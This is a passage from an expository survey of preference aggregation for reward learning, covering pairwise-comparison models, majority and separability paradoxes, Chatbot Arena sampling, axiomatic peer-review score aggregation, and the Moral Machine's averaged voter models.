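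Noothigattu and colleagues describe monotonicity as a kind of participation incentive, because someone who compares a with b knows that the answer can only move the scores of a and b in the direction they prefer. This guarantee covers only the pair being compared, and people care about other pairs too. A voter who ranks a, b, c and truthfully reports b over c raises b relative to every other alternative, including a, and enough such reports will put b first.

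The result also requires that each alternative's score can vary independently. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-feature example with a linear reward function. Describe a by the features (1, 0) and b by (2, 0). The model can fit a vote for a over b better only by lowering the weight on the first feature, which lowers both scores. A third alternative at (0, 1) keeps its score, so a falls relative to it. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) reports language models becoming less likely to produce a response that they had just been trained to prefer. It proves only a weaker guarantee, "local pairwise monotonicity", for a broad family of learning methods.

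### The majority counterexample works with equal counts too

When the data are comparison counts, one alternative has a majority over another if it wins more of their comparisons than it loses. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) forbids scores that reverse the majority order. In the counterexample, a beats b 3 to 2, a beats c 3 to 2, and b beats c 10 to 1, so the majority order is a, b, c. With a's score fixed at 0, Thurstone–Mosteller gives b 0.217 and c −0.751, and Bradley–Terry gives b 0.316 and c −1.256. Both rank b above a, which violates PMC.

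The violation comes from combining one lopsided vote with two narrow ones, not from the third pair having 11 comparisons while the others have 5. It also occurs in the five-person example, which has five comparisons of each pair, and when the three votes here are scaled up to 55 comparisons each. The general proof starts with a tied 5–5 against both b and c, and b beating c 100 to 1. By symmetry, a's score is midway between those of b and c. Slightly increasing a's support then gives it a majority over each of them, but b stays ahead because the scores change continuously with the counts.

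To see how common such cases are, Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majority shares uniformly between 50% and 100%. Thurstone–Mosteller violated PMC in 17.8% of the draws and Bradley–Terry in 16.6%. When all pairs are compared equally often, the exact Bradley–Terry rate can be derived from Borda totals and is one sixth. Real votes don't follow a uniform distribution, so these figures show that violations aren't confined to unusual cases, but they don't estimate how often violations occur in practice.

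### Merging datasets

In the counterexample to pairwise separability, a scores above c in each of two datasets, but not once the analyst merges them.

| Pair | First dataset | Second dataset | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 6–4 | 6–4 | 12–8 |
| c against b | 100–1 | none | 100–1 |
| b against a | none | 100–1 | 100–1 |

On each dataset alone, Thurstone–Mosteller puts a above c by 0.253, because nothing conflicts with the 6–4 vote. On the merged data, it puts c at 1.973, b at 0.987 and a at 0. The merged majorities form a cycle, and the fit overrides the weakest one, a over c. Noothigattu and colleagues call this sensible, which seems right because neither dataset alone contained the evidence that c is stronger than a.

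For Bradley–Terry, this failure depends on unequal counts. If each dataset compares all its pairs equally often, pairwise separability holds, because the fit ranks alternatives by Borda count and wins add up across datasets. Thurstone–Mosteller can violate pairwise separability even with equal counts. With three alternatives, it did so on about 1.5% of randomly drawn pairs of datasets, and the rate rose with more alternatives.

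Using a different rule would not easily avoid the problem. In *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, Csató (2017) proves that no scoring method satisfies both self-consistency and a weak form of separability. Self-consistency requires a player with equal results against stronger opponents to rank higher. The weak form of separability applies only when all players have played the same number of matches, though not necessarily against the same opponents. In his example, players 1 and 3 each draw with 2 and 4 in the first half of a season. In the second half, players 1 and 2 each lose to 3 and draw with 4. Players 1 and 2 are level when each half is ranked separately. Over the whole season, their results differ only in that player 2 has an extra draw with 3, while player 1 has an extra draw with 4, who is weaker. Self-consistency therefore requires player 2 to rank higher,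 which is incompatible with separability.

Bradley–Terry satisfies self-consistency, by the win-total equation, so it cannot satisfy separability. Csató compares the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in every subgroup disappears when the subgroups are combined. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) shows a related conflict between self-consistency and the requirement that matches between other players shouldn't affect how two players rank. This conflict does not arise in round-robin tournaments, where everyone plays everyone.

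### When the designer chooses the pairs

A designer who decides which comparisons voters see can thus change the ranking, even unintentionally, without altering any votes. Chatbot Arena, for example, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform chooses the two models and changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that it concentrates votes on models of similar strength, which take more votes to tell apart.

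They correct for this by dividing each vote's loss by the probability that the platform would show that pair. A pair shown three times as often then counts a third as much per vote, and the fitted scores estimate those that equal sampling would give. The correction restores a's lead over b in the four-alternative example, but in the five-person example it puts b back on top, against the majority. It removes the designer's accidental influence by giving every pair equal weight, which is itself a choice of voting rule. It also makes rare comparisons noisy, since two votes may have to count as much as a hundred, and it cannot make up for missing comparisons.

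The effect of comparing some pairs more often depends on how badly the votes fit the model. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on seven datasets from games and sports and one of Arena votes on 129 language models, and rejected it on all eight. They warn that Elo, the chess rating system that adjusts scores after each game, can fail to produce a consistent ranking under arbitrary matchmaking even when the underlying strengths form no cycle. On the Arena votes, though, Elo predicted results about as well as a method that tracks every pair's win rate separately (average log loss 0.661 against 0.662). The misfit there seems real but small, so the choice of pairs probably matters most for language models with nearly equal scores.

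The designer of a reward-model dataset has fewer safeguards, because annotators never see most pairs of possible responses. The selection of pairs limits which preferences annotators can express, much as a ballot paper does for voters, but the designer can also use it to protect unanimous preferences by choosing which differences in features the comparisons test.

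## Peer review: one scoring function fitted to many reviewers

Conference reviewers report more than a pairwise comparison, which records only which of two alternatives someone prefers. They score each paper on several criteria, such as originality and technical quality, and then give an overall recommendation, often as a number from 1 to 10. Two reviewers who agree on every criterion can disagree about the recommendation because one cares more about originality and the other about thorough experiments. This difference, which the philosopher Carole Lee calls commensuration bias, makes a paper's acceptance depend partly on who happens to review it.

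The organisers of AAAI 2013, a large AI conference, tried to remove this bias by telling reviewers how to combine the scores. On their six-point scale, a paper deserved a "strong accept" if it scored 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. A clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect could meet this standard. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, propose learning from the reviews themselves how to combine criterion scores into a recommendation. They assume that each reviewer uses some monotone function, meaning that a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion gets at least as high a recommendation. Their rule fits a single monotone function f to all the reviews and then uses f to recompute each recommendation. In the terms used so far,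 the reviewers are the voters, the papers are the alternatives and f is the reward function.

### What p and q control

Write x(i,a) for the list of criteria scores that reviewer i gives paper a, and y(i,a) for the overall recommendation. The rule chooses the monotone f that minimises

L(p,q) = { Σᵢ [ Σₐ |y(i,a) − f(x(i,a))|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q),

where the inner sum runs over the papers that reviewer i read, the outer sum runs over reviewers, and p and q can each be anything from 1 to infinity.

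The exponent p determines how the loss combines one reviewer's errors. Suppose f misses one reviewer's recommendations by 1 point on each of three papers, and misses another's by 3 points on a single paper. With p = 1, both reviewers have a loss of 3. With p = 2, the losses are about 1.7 and 3. With p = ∞, only the largest error counts, so the losses are 1 and 3. Fitting with a higher p therefore does more to avoid large errors on individual papers.

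The exponent q does the same across reviewers. With q = 1, the rule minimises the sum of the reviewers' losses, and with q = ∞ it minimises the loss of the reviewer whom f fits worst. If p = q, the rule pools all the reviews regardless of who wrote them.

If several functions minimise the loss, Noothigattu and colleagues choose the one whose fitted values have the smallest sum of squares. They considered fitting a separate function to each reviewer and combining the functions afterwards, but decided that a typical reviewer reads too few papers for this to work.

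### Three axioms in an idealised setting

Peer review has no correct answers to test p and q against, so Noothigattu and colleagues use axioms to choose them. They require the axioms to hold only when every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers give each paper the same criteria scores. The reviewers can then disagree only about how to turn criteria scores into recommendations.

Consensus requires that if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f gives it that recommendation too.

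Efficiency compares two papers, a and b, by sorting each one's recommendations from lowest to highest. If a's list is at least as high as b's at every position, f must score a at least as high as b.

Strategyproofness requires that no reviewer can bring the fitted scores closer to their own true recommendations by misreporting those recommendations. Closeness here means Euclidean distance over all papers at once, but the results also hold for other standard distances.

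Efficiency resembles Pareto optimality (PO), but it is much stronger because sorting the lists discards the information about who gave which rating. Suppose there are three reviewers and two papers.

| | Paper a | Paper b |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Reviewer 3 | 1 | 6 |

Two of the three reviewers prefer a, so pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a to rank above b. But the sorted ratings are 1, 2, 5 for a and 1, 4, 6 for b, so efficiency requires b to score at least as high as a. No rule can satisfy both, so by adopting efficiency, Noothigattu and colleagues give up PMC whatever loss they choose. Giving up PMC is reasonable if a 6 from one reviewer means more than a 5 from another, but much less so if reviewer 3 just gives more extreme ratings than the others.

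### Why only p = q = 1 satisfies all three

The main theorem states that L(p,q) aggregation satisfies consensus, efficiency and strategyproofness if and only if p = q = 1.

L(1,1) is the sum of all the absolute differences between reviewers' recommendations and the fitted ones. When reviewers agree on the criteria scores, f has one value per paper, and the loss splits into a separate sum for each paper a:

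Σᵢ |y(i,a) − f(a)|.

Raising f(a) slightly moves it away from every recommendation at or below it and towards every recommendation above it. The sum is therefore smallest when f(a) is the median recommendation, because neither side then outnumbers the other. With an even number of reviewers, any value between the two middle recommendations gives the same minimum sum, and on a scale without negative numbers the tie-breaking rule selects the lower of the two.

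The argument so far ignores the requirement that f be monotone, but the medians satisfy it automatically. If a scores at least as high as b on every criterion, then each reviewer rates a at least as high as b, because each has a monotone function in mind. The median for a is then at least as high as the median for b. The best fit among all functions is therefore monotone, so requiring monotonicity does not worsen the fit, whereas restricting a reward function to be linear in its features can exclude the best fit.

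The axioms follow from properties of the median. If all recommendations are equal, the median equals them. If one sorted list is at least as high as another at every position, its median is at least as high. A reviewer whose rating is below the median can't pull the median down by giving a lower one, and giving a higher one can only push the median further away.

Efficiency fails for other values, such as those in L(2,1), where each reviewer's loss is the Euclidean distance between their ratings and the fitted scores. In one example, reviewer 1 gives paper a the rating in the first column and rates paper b 0. Reviewer 2 rates a 0 and b 1, and reviewer 3 rates both 0. Neither paper is at least as good as the other on every criterion, so monotonicity imposes no constraint.

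| Reviewer 1's rating of a | Fitted score of a | Fitted score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rising without limit | approaches 0.29 | approaches 0.50 |

In the second row, a has ratings 0, 0, 2 and b has ratings 0, 0, 1, so efficiency requires a to score at least as high as b, but b scores higher. Reviewer 1's higher rating of a has raised b's score more than a's. Each reviewer pulls the pair of fitted scores towards their own pair of ratings, with the same strength at any distance. When reviewer 1's ratings are close to the fitted scores, part of that pull lowers b's score towards 0. As reviewer 1's rating of a rises, nearly all of the pull acts on a's score, so b's score can rise. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a similar failure occurs whenever q = 1 and p is above 1 but finite.

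Any q above 1 violates strategyproofness, even with a single paper. If two reviewers rate it 1 and 0, the fit is 0.5. If the first reports 2 instead, the fit becomes 1, which is what that reviewer wanted. The remaining case, p = ∞ with q = 1, violates consensus. If one reviewer rates two papers 0 and 1 and the other rates them 2 and 1, the rule gives the second paper 0.5, although both reviewers gave it 1. Scores of 1 and 1 fit equally well, so the failure comes from how the rule breaks ties, but nearly all the tied fits violate consensus.

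### How much depends on strategyproofness

The most familiar alternative is L(2,2), or squared error, which gives each paper its mean recommendation. The mean satisfies consensus and efficiency, and only strategyproofness rules it out, so the case for the median depends on how well that axiom is justified.

Strategyproofness assumes that reviewers want every fitted score to be close to their own. A reviewer who cares about which papers get in can still gain by lying. Suppose three reviewers rate a 9, 5 and 6 and rate b 8, 5 and 7, and the conference has room for one paper. The medians are 6 and 7, so b gets in. If the first reviewer, who prefers a, reports 1 for b, then b's median drops to 5 and a gets in. The fitted score for b is now further from the reviewer's true rating, so the lie doesn't violate strategyproofness, even though it benefits the reviewer. The median limits how far one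 extreme rating can move a score, but it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport when papers compete for places.

### The IJCAI 2017 reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues applied L(1,1) to reviews from IJCAI 2017, another large AI conference. The data cover 2,380 papers, 649 of them accepted, with 9,197 reviews by 1,725 reviewers. Reviewers scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale. The researchers recomputed every recommendation with the fitted function, gave each paper the median of its new recommendations, and selected as many papers as the conference had accepted.

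This selection included 79.2% of the 649 accepted papers and replaced the other 135 or so with papers that the conference rejected. A random selection of the same size would have included about 27% of the accepted papers, so the method broadly matches the conference's decisions but changes a substantial number of them.

The overlap cannot show that the changes are improvements. Noothigattu and colleagues believe they are, because the fitted function represents the whole community's opinion, and they say they weren't aiming for a high overlap. But nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so their belief rests on the argument for the method. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of commensuration bias. Programme committees can consider discussions and written comments as well as scores, so some of the 135 changes may come from ignoring everything except the scores. A comparison with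 a selection based on the reviewers' original recommendations would help to separate the two effects.

Two other results from the same data put the 79.2% in context. When the researchers repeated the procedure with only one randomly chosen review per paper, the selection overlapped by about 60% with the one based on all the reviews, so a large part of any such selection depends on who reviewed what. When they varied the loss, L(1,1) and L(2,2) agreed on 88.0% of their selected papers, and L(1,1) and L(3,3) on 82.1%. Replacing medians with squared error would therefore change about 78 papers, more than half the number that differ between the L(1,1) selection and the conference's own. Changing q made more difference than changing p.

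The fitted function differed from a reviewer's recommendations by 0.47 points per review on average, which Noothigattu and colleagues take as a sign that it represents the community reasonably well. Some of that closeness must come from the function's flexibility. Five criteria with ten levels each allow 100,000 combinations of scores, far more than there are reviews. If only one review has a particular combination and no other review conflicts with it, the fit returns that reviewer's own recommendation rather than a view drawn from the community.

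In the fitted function, with the other criteria held at their most common values, technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear influence on the recommendation. Writing and relevance mattered only at very high or very low scores. A weighted sum of the criteria could not represent this pattern.

The theorem doesn't cover these data, however, because the average reviewer read only about five of the 2,380 papers, and reviewers of the same paper could give it different criteria scores.

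### The objections in *No Agreement Without Loss*

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, question whether anyone should use the method in practice. They first argue that, within the idealised setting, the median is too crude because it can give two papers the same score when reviewers clearly prefer one of them.

| Ratings of the first paper | Ratings of the second paper | Lower median of each |
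|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 3, 8 | 8, 8, 9, 8 | 8 and 8 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 2, 3, 9 | 3 and 3 |

They describe the problem as insensitivity to what most reviewers agree on, but the first row doesn't quite fit, because three of its four reviewers rate the papers equally. In the second row, two of the three do prefer the second paper. The axiom they propose, consistency, strengthens efficiency by requiring one paper to score strictly higher than another if its sorted ratings are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. This can conflict with what most reviewers prefer. In the earlier example, where two of three reviewers preferred a, consistency would require b to rank strictly above a. In effect, the axiom requires the rule to use all of the ratings, including those far from the middle.

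Squared error satisfies consistency, as does every L(p,q) where p = q is finite and greater than 1. But Barceló and colleagues prove that no continuous rule can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together. (A rule is continuous if small changes in the ratings cause only small changes in the scores.) For example, say reviewer 1 honestly rates two papers 5 and 5, and reviewer 2 rates them 6 and 5. Consensus fixes the second paper's score at 5, and consistency requires the first paper's score to be higher, so reviewer 1 would like to lower it. If the rule is the mean, the first paper gets 5.5, and reviewer 1 can lower that to 5 by reporting 4 instead of 5, without changing the second paper's score.

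For any other rule with these properties, the proof gradually raises the second paper's agreed score from 4 to 6, while the first paper keeps ratings of 4 and 6. The first paper must score higher at the start and lower at the end, so by continuity the two scores must be equal somewhere in between. The manipulation uses the ratings at that point. A designer therefore has to choose between a rule that responds to every rating and one that nobody can manipulate by exaggerating. This choice matters more for a conference with three or four reviews per paper than for a large electorate, because ignoring the outer ratings of so few reviews discards a lot of information.

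### When reviewers disagree about the criteria

The second group of objections is more damaging because it concerns the conditions under which conferences would use the method. When reviewers can give the same paper different criteria scores, requiring f to be monotone can increase the loss, because the pooled reviews may not be monotone even though each reviewer's own recommendations are.

Barceló and colleagues show that consensus, efficiency and strategyproofness then all fail as originally stated. Their example for consensus needs only one criterion and two reviewers. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

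| | Criterion score of a | Recommendation for a | Criterion score of b | Recommendation for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The reviewers make the same recommendations and differ only in that reviewer 2 gives higher criterion scores. But f can't assign a recommendation of 8 to a criterion score of 2 and a recommendation of 4 to a score of 3. L(1,1) with its tie-breaking rule assigns 4 to both scores, which lowers reviewer 1's recommendation for b from 8 to 4. Paper b now has recommendations of 4 and 8, so it scores 4 by the lower median or 6 by the average, although both reviewers gave it 8.

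The method wrongly treats a difference in how the reviewers use the criterion scale as a difference in what they value. Reviewer 2 can also exploit the method by falsely claiming to rate a at 8. The conflict then disappears and b's score returns to 8. The lower median for a is still 4, so reviewer 2 gets exactly the scores they wanted.

Versions of consensus and efficiency that take the criteria scores into account still hold. If reviewers agree on both a paper's criteria scores and its recommendation, the fit returns that recommendation. If paper a's reviews match or beat paper b's in both respects, after a suitable reordering of the reviewers, a scores at least as high as b. Taking the criteria scores into account doesn't restore consistency, even with squared error. Suppose that reviewer 1 rates a 2 and b 1, reviewer 2 rates a 3 and b 2, and reviewer 1 gave b the same criterion score that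 reviewer 2 gave a. The function must then give those two reviews the same value, which is 2. All four fitted recommendations are then 2, so the papers tie even though both reviewers put a ahead on the criterion and in the recommendation.

The same research also shows that a tiny change in one criterion score can greatly change the result. In the next example, all three reviewers recommend 4 for a, and two recommend 8 for b.

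| | Criterion score of a | Recommendation for a | Criterion score of b | Recommendation for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Reviewer 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Two reviews with a criterion score of 3 recommend 4, and they outweigh the single review with a score of 2.9 that recommends 8. The fit therefore lowers reviewer 1's recommendation for b to 4, and b's median is 4. If reviewer 1 had given b a criterion score of 3.1, nothing would have conflicted with the 8, and b's median would have been 8. Review forms usually allow only whole numbers, which rules out a change this small, but moving the score from 3 to 4 has the same effect. Barceló and colleagues point out that the aim was to make reviewing less arbitrary, but that this sensitivity makes it arbitrary in a new way.

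As a possible remedy, they fit a linear function to each reviewer, combine the functions into one, and apply it to each paper's combined criteria scores. This restores continuity, and it restores consistency if every criterion matters to at least one reviewer. But it loses consensus, because a linear function may not reproduce a recommendation even when every reviewer agrees on it. They offer the method only as a proof of concept. It would also have been hard to apply at IJCAI, where about 40% of reviewers rated five papers or fewer, too few to determine a linear function's five weights and constant.

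### Use at AAAI 2022 and later work

AAAI 2022 used the method in its final decision phase to flag reviews, without replacing anyone's recommendation. Gouk and Shah, in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, report that reviewers scored eight criteria and gave an overall recommendation on a ten-point scale. In 177 reviews, the recommendation differed from the fitted one by 2 points or more, and the largest difference was 7. The organisers notified the people in charge of those papers, the equivalent of a journal's associate editors.

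This use of the method is much less exposed to the objections, since a person can look at a flagged review before anything happens to the paper. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2021) had already suggested showing the fitted recommendations beside the originals as an alternative to replacing them, in the journal version of the original paper. But a flag doesn't show whether a reviewer has unusual priorities or just uses the criteria scales differently. Gouk and Shah call the deployment successful, but the figures show only that reviewers combined criteria in very different ways, not whether the notifications led to better decisions.

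Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, say that several AI conferences and some admissions processes have used the L(1,1) method. Their discussion of earlier work doesn't mention the objections of Barceló and colleagues. They object instead that choosing freely among all monotone functions overfits when there are few reviews. Their method still allows any monotone function, but it penalises distance from a linear one and uses held-out data to set the penalty's strength. They prove that it can learn any monotone function given enough data, and that it does nearly as well as linear regression when the true function is linear.

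The new method no longer uses the axioms to choose a loss. Kitch and Shah argue that the axioms may be unnecessary where the main aim is accurate prediction, as when a clinician estimates a patient's risk. They judge a fit by its expected squared error, which favours estimates close to the mean, and a reviewer can move the mean by exaggerating.

They also applied the method to reviews from ICLR 2026, another AI conference, and estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would change without commensuration bias. This estimate relies on a simplified model of how reviews lead to decisions. Like the IJCAI overlap, it measures how many decisions would change, not whether the new ones would be better.

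## The Moral Machine: one fitted model per voter, then an average

The peer-review method fits one function to all reviewers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) instead fits a separate linear model to each of 1.3 million people, using about 14 comparisons per person, and then averages the models' parameters. Averaging linear models guarantees Pareto optimality (PO) with respect to those models, even for alternatives that nobody has compared, but it makes the outcome depend on how strong each person's preferences appear in their model.

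The comparisons came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. A session has 13 of these dilemmas, and the dataset contains 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people. Each possible outcome has 23 features, which record whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 kinds of character (a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a dog and so on), and the total number of characters.

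The researchers gave each voter i a Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which the utility of an outcome x is normally distributed with mean βᵢ·x and variance ½. The vector βᵢ holds the voter's 23 weights, and βᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the features. The voter then prefers x to z with probability

Pr(x≻z) = Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Maximum likelihood gives βᵢ from that voter's own answers. The summary model uses the average of the N vectors,

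β̄ = (1/N) Σ βᵢ,

and in a new dilemma the car chooses the outcome with the highest β̄·x. The averaging happens in advance because a car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues intended the system only for cases in which the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

### In what sense the average minimises a loss

The loss-based rules in earlier sections penalise disagreement with people's judgements. Here that kind of loss appears only in the separate fits, and a second loss measures how far the summary model is from the voters' models. Noothigattu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. The average of the voters' utilities for x is normal with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N). Its divergence from a summary model with vector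 β is a constant plus

(β·x − β̄·x)².

Setting β = β̄ makes this term zero for every x, so the same vector is the best summary for every outcome. Minimising the total divergence between the voters' models and the summary gives the same answer, because that total is Σ (βᵢ·x − β·x)², and a mean minimises the sum of squared distances.

The researchers wanted the summary to reproduce the share of voters who hold each ranking, but they found no explicit formula for those shares and used utilities as a proxy. The proxy is poor when voters are sharply divided. If two equal camps have opposite vectors, the average is zero, and the summary describes people who are equally likely to choose either option in every dilemma, even though everyone in both camps has firm views.

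### Why the voting rule stops mattering

With three or more outcomes, voting rules can pick different winners. In the five-person example, the Borda count picks b and the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories, picks a. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that such conflicts can't occur when the share of voters with each ranking equals the probability that the summary model assigns to it.

Their proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Outcome a swap-dominates b if every ranking that places a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. A voting rule, which may select several tied winners, is swap-dominance efficient if, whenever it selects b, it also selects every outcome that swap-dominates b.

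Any rule has this property if it treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike and is monotonic, meaning that raising a winner on some ballots keeps it a winner and doesn't turn any loser into a winner. Suppose such a rule selected b but not a, although a swap-dominates b. Each ranking with a above b then has at least as many ballots as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. On the surplus ballots, moving b up to just below a means that b still wins and a still loses. Moving a down to where b used to be cannot then make a win. The ballots are now the original ones with a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats alternatives alike must select a, which is a contradiction.

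Under a Thurstone–Mosteller model, an outcome with a higher mean utility swap-dominates one with a lower mean, because the noise is more likely to preserve their order than to reverse it. The outcome with the highest β̄·x therefore swap-dominates all the others, and plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules select it. The same holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings.

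The second property, stability, requires that if some options are removed and at least one winner remains, the winners on the shorter list are exactly the old winners still available. The Borda count is not stable in general, since removing c from the five-person example changes its choice from b to a. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that Borda and Copeland are stable when the votes come from a Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model. Both rules then select exactly the options with the highest mean utility, and removing other options doesn't change which of the remaining ones have the highest mean utility.

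These theorems are correct, but they concern the summary model's electorate, not the 1.3 million voters. In the five-person example, neither a nor b swap-dominates the other, because two people rank the answers b, c, a and nobody ranks them a, c, b, while three rank them a, b, c and nobody ranks them b, a, c. No single Thurstone–Mosteller model can produce such an electorate, so the averaging step has already removed the kind of disagreement that makes voting rules differ. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might summarise the voters more accurately, but note that their theory would not apply to it.

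In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the approach to two weaker relations. The first holds when a majority prefers a to b, and the second when a appears at least as often as b in the top j places, for every j. They again find that many rules agree on a winner, provided that the model orders all alternatives consistently by the chosen relation, which again excludes majority cycles.

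### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas. Its choice matched the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. A Borda count with two outcomes is a majority vote, so the averaged model seldom contradicted the majority of sampled votes in those cases. Because the votes were sampled from the individual models, the test measures only the error introduced by averaging, not any error in the individual models.

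To check the individual fits, the researchers used simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, 10 features and five outcomes per dilemma, the fitted models produced the right Borda winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, accuracy fell to 74.6%. The real voters each answered about 14 questions, with 23 features, so their individual models are probably much less accurate. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel across voters, and doubling the simulated voters to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%. But errors that many voters share, such as overlooking the traffic light in the picture, would not cancel.

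Averaging was also easy here because voters' weights were fairly similar. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining voters on the Moral Machine answers and two other datasets, and found this similarity in all three. Every method served the voters well. The 98.2% is therefore weak evidence of what averaging does to a divided population.

### Unanimity and the cone of voters' vectors

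Write a − b for the difference between the features of two outcomes. If every voter's vector scores a above b, then βᵢ·(a − b) > 0 for every i, and for any positive weights wᵢ

(Σ wᵢβᵢ)·(a − b) = Σ wᵢ[βᵢ·(a − b)] > 0.

So the average satisfies PO, as does any other sum of the voters' vectors with positive weights. This holds regardless of which pairs the voters compared or what else is on the list. A single linear function fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons isn't guaranteed to satisfy PO, because its vector may not be such a sum.

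The guarantee applies to the fitted models, which may not match the voters' actual preferences. If every voter prefers a to b but a few of the fitted models do not, the models are not unanimous, so PO does not constrain how the rule ranks a and b. Hollender and Kraiczy show that even a model fitted to one voter can contradict that voter's comparisons if the fitting procedure fixes the vector's length.

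A converse also holds, and it shows that weighted sums are essentially the only linear rules that protect unanimity everywhere. The set of all sums Σ wᵢβᵢ with non-negative weights is called the cone of the voters' vectors. In two dimensions, if all the vectors lie on one side of a line, the cone is the wedge between the two outermost ones. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, states that for any vector θ exactly one of the following is true:

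- θ lies in the cone.
- There is a direction d with βᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every voter i, but θ·d < 0.

Suppose that θ lies outside the cone and that there is a direction u that every voter strictly favours. By the lemma, there is a direction d that θ opposes but no voter does. Some voters may be indifferent to d, but every voter strictly favours d + εu for any ε > 0, and θ still opposes it if ε is small enough. If two outcomes differ by d + εu, then θ reverses a unanimous preference. So a vector that respects every possible unanimous preference must lie in the cone. Conversely, any non-zero vector in the cone gives at least one voter a positive weight, so it respects every unanimous preference by the same calculation as for the average.

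For example, suppose that outcomes differ only in how many passengers and pedestrians they spare. One voter counts only passengers and has the vector (1, 0), while another counts only pedestrians and has (0, 1). The cone consists of all vectors with no negative entries. The vector (1, −0.2) lies just outside it and gives a score of 1.2 to an outcome that spares 3 passengers and 9 pedestrians. An outcome that spares 2 passengers and 1 pedestrian scores 1.8, so the car would choose it even though both voters prefer the first outcome.

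The converse requires outcomes that differ in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy also define PO over such outcomes, for reward models that must score unseen responses. On a short fixed list, a vector slightly outside the cone may still satisfy PO, because the list may contain no pair that it ranks against a unanimous preference.

When no direction has unanimous support, every vector satisfies PO trivially. This is probably true of the Moral Machine, because almost any direction is likely to conflict with at least one of the 1.3 million rough fits. Hollender and Kraiczy make a similar point about large groups of raters, and argue that PO matters more when the voters are a handful of written principles. For the same reason, the cone condition is more useful for a small committee than for a mass survey.

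### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a closely related result in 1955. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. Stronger unanimity conditions also rule out negative weights. The mathematics is much the same because expected utility is linear in a lottery's probabilities, just as a linear score is linear in an outcome's features. But Harsanyi derived linearity from axioms about rational choice under risk, while Noothigattu and colleagues assumed it to make the fitting manageable. People's moral judgements may not be linear in the 23 features.

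In both settings, unanimity doesn't determine the weights, because even giving one voter all the weight produces a vector in the cone. Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of each voter's utilities. Neither expected-utility theory nor rankings fix that scale, because doubling a voter's vector doesn't change how it orders any two outcomes.

### What a longer vector buys

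Now suppose that two voters count only passengers and a third counts only pedestrians. The car can spare one passenger or one pedestrian.

| Third voter's vector | Average of the three vectors | Score for the passenger | Score for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| (0, 3) | (0.67, 1) | 0.67 | 1 |

The third voter ranks all outcomes the same way in both rows, but the longer vector reverses the decision. The reversed decision also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), since two of the three voters would spare the passenger. A Borda count over rankings sampled from the three models would spare the passenger, because the passenger gets about 56% of the sampled votes.

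In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the length of a voter's vector measures how consistently that voter answers. The two voters with length 1 would choose the passenger in this dilemma 84% of the time, and a third voter with length 3 would choose the pedestrian 99.9% of the time. Averaging therefore treats consistent answers as strong preferences. A voter who answers consistently may care more, but may also just be paying closer attention or applying a simple rule.

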